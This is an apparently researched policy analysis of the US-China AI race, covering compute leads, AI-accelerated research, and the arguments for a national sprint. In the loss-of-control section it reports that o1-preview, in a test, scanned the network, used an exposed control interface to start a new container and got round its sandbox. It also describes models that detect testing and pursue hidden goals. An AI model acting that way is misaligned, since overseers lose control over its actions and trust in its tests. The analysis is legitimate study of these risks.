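| Parrack's conversion, no leaks | 1.9 | 18 months |
| AI does all the research labour, no leaks or duplicated work | 3.5 | 37 months |
| Chinese lab reproduces each model six months after release, and the American lab releases at once | 1.9 | 6 months |
| Chinese agents steal the newest weights at the end of the year | 1.9 | near zero |

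The actual lead has been closer to the cases with leaks. If American labs were 1.9 times as fast and nothing leaked, their lead should have grown by nearly 11 months every year, yet estimates for late 2026 put the whole lead at six to nine months. Either Chinese labs have been getting a lot from American ones or the figure of 1.9 is too high.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal performance data, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration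 to AI assistance.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the data include other labs' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

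Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the doubling is real, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the study.) Capabilities depend on training compute and software, and training compute has not grown any faster than before. If software used to supply half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better software depends in turn on research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress grows as the square root of labour, so labour must rise by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because a lab that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

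Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company wrote in its filing for a share listing that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models from July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

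The blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, he argues that Anthropic may just have got an improvement later than OpenAI did. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a separate acceleration, one might expect the pace at the overall frontier to have doubled twice, and it has not. Epoch AI also found that progress on three of four measures had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. METR accepts that other factors probably played a larger part than AI assistance in late 2025, so the dispute is mainly about the months since then.

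Tadepalli's objection matters more for the compute lead. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so their employer has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that this extra research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but research compute is separate. If Tadepalli is right, a Chinese lab with equally good AI assistants but few chips would get much less of the speed-up.

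OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He conceded that it would help competitors but thought the industry urgently needed a shared measure for safety rules. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

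The record shows that the pace changed but not why. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using spare compute. If so, the steep line partly reflects a backlog and should flatten. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the line's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

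Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but its loss was barely different. The gains came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that the loss of OpenAI's models had broken its trend while two indices of capability had not. They suggested this was because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

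Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence than either curve about whether AI is speeding up AI research, because METR looked at how the work was done. The study makes a real speedup at one American lab likely, but doesn't show how large it is. Nobody has published a comparable study of a Chinese lab, so we can only guess how AI is affecting the gap between the two countries.

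### Turning point or gradual process

People who accept that AI is speeding up research still disagree about where this leads. Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, since labs have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter export controls expect the United States to reach the far end of that spectrum, full recursive self-improvement, within months and think it needs to use its compute lead before then. Jensen Huang and other opponents of the controls see full recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal course of AI development.

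Much of this disagreement comes down to a single number. Suppose that AI does all of a lab's research and that the lab's stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, who then improve the software again, but the easy improvements run out as they go. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the balance between these two effects with a parameter, r, which one can estimate like this:

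r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. In the simplest version of such a model, if r is 2, the second doubling takes about four months and the third takes three. If r is 0.5, the second takes a year and the third takes two years.

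A lead of a few months matters far more if r is above 1. In Davidson's illustrative chart, the explosive curves rise steeply between five and eight months after automation. A lab seven months behind might only just have automated its own research by the time the leader's software was thousands of times better. If r is below 1, the same head start matters less every year. The leader still benefits from its extra chips, but it never gets out of reach.

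Nobody outside the labs can estimate r well, partly because some algorithms work better when a lab uses more compute with them. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a company's 2026 model does as well as its 2025 methods would have done with 3.3 times the compute. Part of that gain depends on the company having tripled the size of its training run. At the 2025 scale, the new methods would have been worth a factor of 2.5. The lower figure is the right one for an intelligence explosion, because the number of chips stays nearly constant, and using it somewhat lowers the estimated likelihood of an explosion. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

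The need for experiments could also slow progress. In the formula Tadepalli uses, ten times the research labour with no extra chips makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. The gain would be even smaller if experiments are harder to replace with labour than the formula assumes. But Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly, so people still do the parts the agents do badly.

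The evidence from 2026 fits both views, since both allow AI to speed up research for a while. Seeing whether research kept accelerating at a lab that stopped adding chips would help distinguish them, but labs have been adding chips too quickly to test this.

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that there is no threshold at which a country "has" superintelligence. The size of the gap matters, so an American lab a week ahead of a Chinese one would gain very little. Even if there were a turning point, the leader would gain a decisive advantage only if the follower could not reach the same point by stealing or copying the leader's work.

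### From better AI to dominance

The more modest argument for dominance is economic and does not require better models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* treats AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on a country's compute. With roughly nine times as many chips, Parrack argues, the United States could field about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy and in the military. If China spent half its compute on research and one American lab matched that effort, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left over for everything else. If five competing American labs each matched it, the ratio would be 13 to 1.

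Nine times as many AI workers do not produce nine times as much. A firm that already has plenty of good analysis gains little from more of it, and soon needs machines, materials and permits. Those who expect industrial growth to bring dominance reply that superintelligence would remove these limits by designing robots that build factories and more robots. Delaney includes this among the reasons to expect a decisive advantage, arguing that chip production and algorithms both have room to improve by many orders of magnitude, and that a leader could turn its AI lead into an industrial lead and then a military one.

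But the growth would have to start from existing factories and power stations, so China's advantage in electricity would help it. A China with slightly worse AI and much more electricity might build robots faster. For the industrial route to work, the United States would therefore need a large lead in AI capability that lasted a long time, perhaps years, while it built plants that satellites can see.

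A quicker route might be "wonder weapons", which a superintelligence could invent and a rival could not counter, perhaps because the rival did not understand how they worked. The leader might also use its AI to interfere with a rival's AI development, which would keep the gap from closing. These possibilities are hard to assess because they are supposed to be unforeseeable. But engineers would still have to test a new weapon, factories would have to produce it in quantity, and soldiers would have to learn to use it. Each stage would take time and give the rival a chance to notice.

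Technical superiority also often fails to deliver political results. The United States was vastly better armed than the Taliban but left Afghanistan in 2021 without defeating them. That war is an imperfect guide, because Washington chose to limit what it spent there, and superintelligence might make fighting much cheaper. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a country prevail from an overwhelming one that lets it prevail at negligible cost. A government with only the first kind might decide that subduing China was not worth it.

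Nuclear retaliation would do enormous damage, so a decisive advantage over a nuclear power requires some way to defeat its second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a first attack. The attacker would have to destroy missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and on submarines at nearly the same time, cut the links between the leadership and the launch crews, or shoot down whatever the victim fired. Better AI could plausibly help with each of these, for example by searching sensor data for hidden launchers or guiding interceptors.

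The attack would have to work almost perfectly. If a country had 600 warheads and a first strike destroyed 95% of them, the remaining 30 could destroy many cities. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could manage this. A state can make a disabling cyberattack very difficult by disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Delaney also considers a more speculative scheme in which swarms of miniature drones jam the launch mechanisms with small explosions, but expects that potentially dozens of warheads would still be ready for use.

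A leader would also have to trust the plan without rehearsing it. If an AI estimated a 99% chance of complete success, the president would have to trust both the AI and its estimate, and accept a 1% chance of losing American cities. Missile defences are less of a gamble because a country can build them gradually, but a rival can see them being built and add warheads or decoys.

None of this proves that nuclear deterrence would survive a superintelligence with years to work on the problem and an industrial base to match, but those who expect it to fail soon still bear the burden of proof. A lead of a year or two might well give the United States large advantages in espionage, conventional war and trade, which Hendrycks and colleagues would call only subnuclear dominance. A government that sprinted in the hope of a decisive strategic advantage could take all the risks and gain only these advantages.

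### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A recent discovery is a small test of what a capability lead is worth. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms, and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

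Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had issued a call to "immediately accelerate the transition to post-quantum cryptography", which Tangermann (2026) quotes in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. Post-quantum methods rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The warnings unsettled markets, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the two companies then coordinated their statements to calm people.

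*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the New York Times has since identified the target as elliptic curve cryptography. Web browsers, messaging services, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets all use it. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November.

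The lead clearly produced something of strategic value. The American government learned of a flaw in widely used encryption, apparently before any rival did, and had time to protect its own networks. An intelligence agency that secretly exploited such a flaw might read a great deal of foreign traffic. The discovery needed no factory or test range, so mathematics is about the most favourable field for turning better AI into power quickly.

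Even so, the advantage looks temporary. If the newspaper's sources are right, a second lab had reached the same result by November. The United States depends on the same encryption as everyone else, so it could not keep the flaw for its own use without leaving American banks and companies exposed, and it could not warn them to switch encryption without alerting its rivals. Cryptographers already had a replacement ready, because they had spent years preparing for quantum computers. A rival that takes the warning seriously can adopt the replacement without a superintelligence of its own.

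Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies are restricting access to the cryptographic research. That protects the method, but Chinese labs now know from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". If Chinese models trail by six to nine months and Anthropic's models first found the weakness in October, Chinese labs could find it on their own between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of that year. Any bank or ministry in either country that takes longer could by then be vulnerable to more than one government.

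## What is the case for a national sprint, and does it hold?

Supporters of a sprint expect superintelligence to bring advantages much larger than a flaw in internet encryption, and ones that China could not match within a few months. Their argument, put together from several authors, has five premises:

1. The first country to reach superintelligence with enough of a lead gains a decisive strategic advantage.
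2. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever the United States does.
3. The United States can be first, because it has the most compute.
4. Its lead may not last.
5. An American victory would be better than a Chinese one.

Supporters of a sprint conclude that the United States should make a deliberate national effort to reach superintelligence first. That does not quite follow from their five stated premises, because one also has to believe that such an effort would beat what American companies would achieve anyway, and that the gain would outweigh the added danger. They spend much less time on this sixth, unstated premise than on the other five.

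### Aschenbrenner's argument from a closing lead

The current form of the argument dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He supports the first premise with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country that reached it one to three years before its rivals could have a similar edge. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

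The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win a conventional war quickly. It gives little support to Aschenbrenner's further claim that superintelligence would let a country disarm a nuclear power, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also spent decades building its equipment and training people to use it.

Most of the essay's urgency comes from the fourth premise. Aschenbrenner argued that China could still "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", although many people in 2024 thought export controls had put it out of contention. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, and he expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. He thought American labs' better algorithms might soon give them the same advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that Chinese spies could easily steal those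 algorithms.

He thought there was a reasonable chance that China would make 7-nanometre AI chips on a large scale within a few years, but Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's. His warning about theft has held up better, since Chinese models remain only months behind American ones despite the shortage of chips.

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for safety. He fears that a close race would force both sides through an intelligence explosion at full speed, with no time to check whether they could control the result. A country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it, for example by pausing for six months to work on safety. He contrasts a two-year lead for the United States and its democratic allies with a two-month lead, which would leave no margin. The present capability lead is six to nine months, and a six-month pause would use up most of it, so his plan requires a longer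 lead than the United States has now.

### The Manhattan Project proposals

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the idea its top recommendation. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The Commission defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence.

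All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The recommendation does not mention a compute lead and attaches no safety conditions. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, justified it to Axios (2025) by saying that the United States should assume China could at any moment prove further ahead than anyone had thought, and should not count on US intelligence agencies for warning. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, worried about Americans being complacent while China surged ahead.

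The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare" in The Obsolete Newsletter. Kuiken's explanation partly supports this complaint, because a possible surprise would justify a crash programme against any capable rival in any year. Kuiken and Schriver have since gained influence. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair.

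The comparison with the Manhattan Project has spread well beyond the Commission. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The historian Adam Tooze rejects the comparison in the Chinese outlet Caixin, pointing out that AI came from private companies and grew out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Kuiken answers that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also worked through contracts with industry.

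Tooze's point matters more for the sixth premise. In 1942 only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb, whereas American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI for their own reasons. A national project would have to add something to this private spending. It could give data centres priority for power and equipment, as the Commission proposes, or it could pool the companies' chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, a single lab with the chips of five equal labs would work about 2.2 times as fast as any one of them. Pooling is probably the best reason to think a national project would be faster than the market, but the Commission's contracts would leave the companies separate.

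A government could also provide better security, which is the main concern of *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study published by the firm Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project might operate and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and intelligence officers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and they argue that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures the labs.

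The study's interviewees described how an American lab might lose a race it seemed to be winning. Once the lab got noticeably close to superintelligence, Chinese agents would copy what they needed and then quietly sabotage the lab's further work, while Chinese companies finished building it. The faster the American lab worked, the sooner China would have something to steal. Much of the study rests on anonymous testimony, and some passages are redacted, so outsiders cannot check how bad the problem is. Some cases are public, though, such as that of the former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

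Harris and Harris recommend new data centres with security built in from the start, research sites far from cities, and close surveillance of staff. They also want leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to approve the most dangerous training runs. Most of these measures would slow the work at first, because data centres take time to build and some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco. The project they describe would do more to protect a lead than to speed up development, although they also want it to disrupt rival projects and think the race has already begun.

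### A closing lead and a wide one

The newest call for a sprint relies on a very different picture of the lead. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) appeared in Newsweek in November, the week Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. It cites Epoch AI's estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, even though smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. Croucher argues that this advantage could compound once AI starts to build its successors, because automated researchers run on chips.

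Croucher uses "sprint" to mean three things: building faster at home, guarding the chips, and using the wider lead to gain time for safety. The third is nearly the opposite of a sprint in the strict sense. Like Aschenbrenner, Croucher wants the country to move fast now so that it can slow down later.

Aschenbrenner and Kuiken say that the United States should hurry because China may catch up, while Croucher says that it should hurry because it is far enough ahead to pull away. The two arguments support the same policy but depend on opposite facts about how long the lead will last. A durable lead removes the need to hurry, while one that is about to disappear gives good reason to hurry but much less chance of a decisive win, because China would be close enough to copy the result or reach it soon afterwards. News that Chinese factories had learned to make high-bandwidth memory at scale would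 strengthen the case for urgency and weaken the case that America can win, and news that they had failed would do the reverse.

A supporter of a sprint can consistently claim that the lead is wide now but will close in a few years, as Rhodium Group forecasts if enforcement is strict and Chinese chip production is strong. This argument requires superintelligence to be close enough to reach before the lead shrinks, and to bring a decisive advantage quickly once it arrives. If superintelligence came in 2032, a sprint that began in 2027 would not reach it until after the years when the lead was widest.

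Another way to combine the two pictures is to say that the compute lead is durable but the capability lead is fragile, which fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well. The capability lead is fragile mostly because of theft and distillation. Working faster would not prevent either, and it would give thieves more to take. Better security and tighter control over access to models would help, whether or not the country sprinted.

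### The Manhattan Trap

A supporter of a sprint might grant all this and still think the prize justifies the attempt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the size of the prize is what makes the race so dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They make these assumptions because nobody would have reason to race otherwise, and then work out what else would follow.

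The first danger is war. If China also believes that an American superintelligence would put it at America's mercy, it has reason to stop the project by force or sabotage. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not understand what is at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely given the data centres it would need. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time for safety. Chinese espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because it would erase the American lead if it succeeded and make force more attractive to China if it failed.

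The second danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain an AI that acts in ways they did not intend. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for behaviour that looks right, but Rendall and colleagues explain that many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. The difference between those goals may appear only later, when the model has more power or freedom. Testing does not reliably reveal it, because the best models can often tell when they are being tested. A model can also cause harm without being hostile, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference.

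Harris and Harris give a small example from a test of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The testers asked it to find a piece of text inside a software container, a closed-off environment on a computer, but a bug stopped the container from starting. The model scanned the network to find out why and found a control interface that the testers had left exposed. It used the interface to start a new container that printed the text, completing the task in a way nobody had planned. This was harmless in a hacking exercise, but such behaviour would be much more dangerous in a system that can defeat armies.

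Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely, and more serious, if the case for racing is correct, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. An AI that could overwhelm every other country's military could presumably overwhelm its owner's too. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains or intervene in time. Sudden improvement leaves engineers little time to find out whether methods that controlled a weaker system still work on a stronger one. A race also gives each side a reason to move people and chips from safety work to making models more capable.

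A supporter could answer that a leader might pull away gradually, which would give engineers more time to work on control. But a slower route that reduces the danger of losing control also increases the danger from China, which would have more time to notice that it was losing and react.

The third danger is to American democracy. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries. Katzke and Futerman think that this would make a coup much easier, and that the speed and secrecy a race requires make proper oversight less likely. This is a problem for the argument that the United States should sprint to defend democracy against the Chinese Communist Party.

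Harris and Harris accept much of this. They write that the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and they want something like the nuclear chain of command to keep anyone from using it alone. The nuclear system is a strange model for that purpose because, as Gibbons points out, the president has sole authority to launch American nuclear weapons.

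### Putting numbers on the gamble

Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government might still race. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China develops superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about its own survival considers both outcomes equally bad, so it accepts the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

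The example leaves out the other ways a sprint can fail. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of provoking a war and a 5% chance that China gets there first anyway. The total chance of disaster is then about 19% (1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), almost the same as for holding back. If haste also doubles the chance of losing control from 10% to 20%, the total rises to about 28%, and the sprint is clearly the worse choice.

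Harris and Harris asked 12 current and former lab researchers about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and report that typical estimates run from 10% to 80%. Researchers with a financial stake in the labs gave much the same answers as those without one. The sample is tiny and the figures are guesses, but the 10% in the example is at the optimistic end of the range. Harris and Harris still favour going ahead, because they are optimistic that engineers can solve the control problem well enough and think a Chinese superintelligence would be far worse than the cost of a project.

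Kuiken gave a similar answer when Axios asked about loss of control. He acknowledged the risks but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That preference settles who should control a superintelligence if somebody can, but it makes little difference which country built one that nobody can control.

The second premise provides a better reply. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, the United States cannot avoid the danger by staying out. A hasty American project should then be compared with whatever would happen otherwise, and only the danger it adds counts against it. But the most likely alternative is that American companies keep building AI at their own pace. To be justified, a sprint would have to be safer than that or bring benefits that outweigh the added danger, and it is hard to see how a project that aims at maximum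 speed would be safer.

### Restraint by one side does not bind the other

Supporters of a sprint also reply that if the United States held back, China would be free to carry on. Katzke and Futerman agree that restraint by one side alone would fail. In their view each country would prefer that neither raced, but would race if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Their illustration uses these values, where a higher number is better:

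| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| The US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, so with these numbers the United States needs to be only about 11% confident that China will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be good enough.

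The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were 8 instead of 2, the United States would need to be at least a third sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 12, making a solitary victory better than mutual restraint, the United States would do best to race whatever China did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman choose 2 because they think a lone winner would still face war, loss of control and the concentration of power. Someone who expects the United States to win safely would choose a much higher number, and the game can't establish how large these dangers are.

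Aschenbrenner thinks no treaty would be stable. He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s worked because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a few could dominate everyone else. An agreement not to build superintelligence would have the same problem if a lead of a few months were decisive, because breaking out of it would be easy and the reward enormous.

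Katzke and Futerman answer that cheating would be visible. In 2024 they expected a superintelligence project to need huge, recognisable data centres and to be fairly separate from civilian AI, and such projects are the easiest to verify. That is harder to believe in 2026, because companies now speed up their own research with the kind of coding agents they sell, and one data centre can both serve customers and support this research. Katzke and Futerman also warn that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

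So the argument against one-sided restraint has become stronger, but it only answers people who want the United States to stop and hope for the best, and the United States has other choices. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common aim of staying ahead of China in technology generally. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", which assumes that nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go. RAND wants the government to keep its options open by spending money now on things such as AI safety, better information about frontier AI at home and abroad, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. Someone could accept most of the five premises and still prefer this strategy to a sprint.

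Aschenbrenner proposes to negotiate once the United States has nearly won. When China could see that it would lose, Washington would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and a ban on further spread. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first, and that an American government would care enough about safety to prioritise such rules. The promise would also be hard to believe, because China would have to give up its own programme just as the United States was about to become strong enough to break any agreement. Aschenbrenner himself writes that rivals will have a big incentive to disable each other's clusters before anyone gains a permanent lead.

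### What the argument depends on

The argument depends most on the first premise and the unstated sixth one. If superintelligence brought large but not decisive advantages, the United States would still want to be ahead, but would have little reason to accept a double-digit chance of catastrophe to get there quickly. The first premise also has the thinnest evidence. The third premise, that the United States can be first, is the best supported, but a six-month lead would matter little if China could copy the result in less time.

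The second premise is that superintelligence may come soon and that someone will build it whatever the United States does. The first part looks stronger now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic, but the second has become a weaker argument for a sprint. If an American company would build it, the United States has no rival to beat, and the evidence that China intends to build it is disputed. Harris and Harris point to Chinese infrastructure investment worth about $250 billion, adjusted for purchasing power, as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence strategy. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing, at least in public, and warn that American talk of a race could give it reason to start.

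The fourth premise is likely to fail first, because it depends on things that can change within months, such as chip licences, smuggling and the security of the labs. The argument from a closing lead will lose much of its force if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, after the November measures against remote access, smuggling and distillation, and the argument from a wide lead will lose much of its force if they catch up. Advocates could switch between the two arguments and recommend a sprint in either case, but then they would not be relying on the lead's durability and would have to make the case from the decisive advantage alone.

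## What would a lead held by a coalition of democracies be for?

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies hold the lead in AI together and use it to get the rest of the world to join them on their terms. This was a few months after Aschenbrenner's essays and a month before the Commission called for a new Manhattan Project. Like them, Amodei wants to be well ahead of China before AI becomes extremely powerful. He says more than they do about what the lead is for, although his answer has since changed.

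### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls his plan an "entente strategy", a term from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace. He thinks it will probably make the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on much more effective, so democracies would have to gain the upper hand deliberately.

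The coalition would first secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. In the best case, this leads to an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union broke up, in which democracies are permanently dominant.

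Amodei writes that the coalition's advantage might be only temporary, but the plan's final stage needs a lasting one. A government that expects to catch up within a year can refuse the offer and wait. The plan therefore depends on something close to a decisive strategic advantage, even though the coalition would rather win its rivals over than subdue them.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024) made a similar proposal, urging the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment, and Jason Matheny, who led RAND, wrote it with two colleagues, and Amodei thanks Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on a later essay about the coalition. Similar proposals from Anthropic, RAND and Carnegie come partly from people who discuss these ideas with each other, so their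 agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### From fast scaling to a buffer

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to use AI to seize power, because China combines the second-best AI in the world with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Today's autocracies are limited by what people will do when ordered, and AI would remove that limit. Amodei thinks even a balance of power would not solve this, because each bloc could still use AI to repress its own population. He also fears that an authoritarian country would gain a runaway lead if it reached recursive self-improvement first.

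In this essay the coalition gains time mostly by slowing its rivals. Without chips and chipmaking equipment, autocracies would take a few more years to build powerful AI, and democracies could "spend" that buffer on building it more carefully. Amodei still wants them to move fast enough to win comfortably. At the time he considered it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because the recipe is simple and authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. (In September 2026 he nevertheless called for a slowdown.)

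In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes detailed rules for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, share intelligence, and ensure that together they produce enough AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. In return, each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Every state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies would join first, then less natural partners willing to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world.

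These conditions make the offer much harder for Beijing to accept. In 2024 China could have joined by giving up the competition, but under the 2026 rules it would also have to give up a form of control that Amodei says the Party already practises. Amodei also raises the possibility that autocracy will no longer be acceptable to people once powerful AI exists, and he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the coalition would never let them in without a change of regime.

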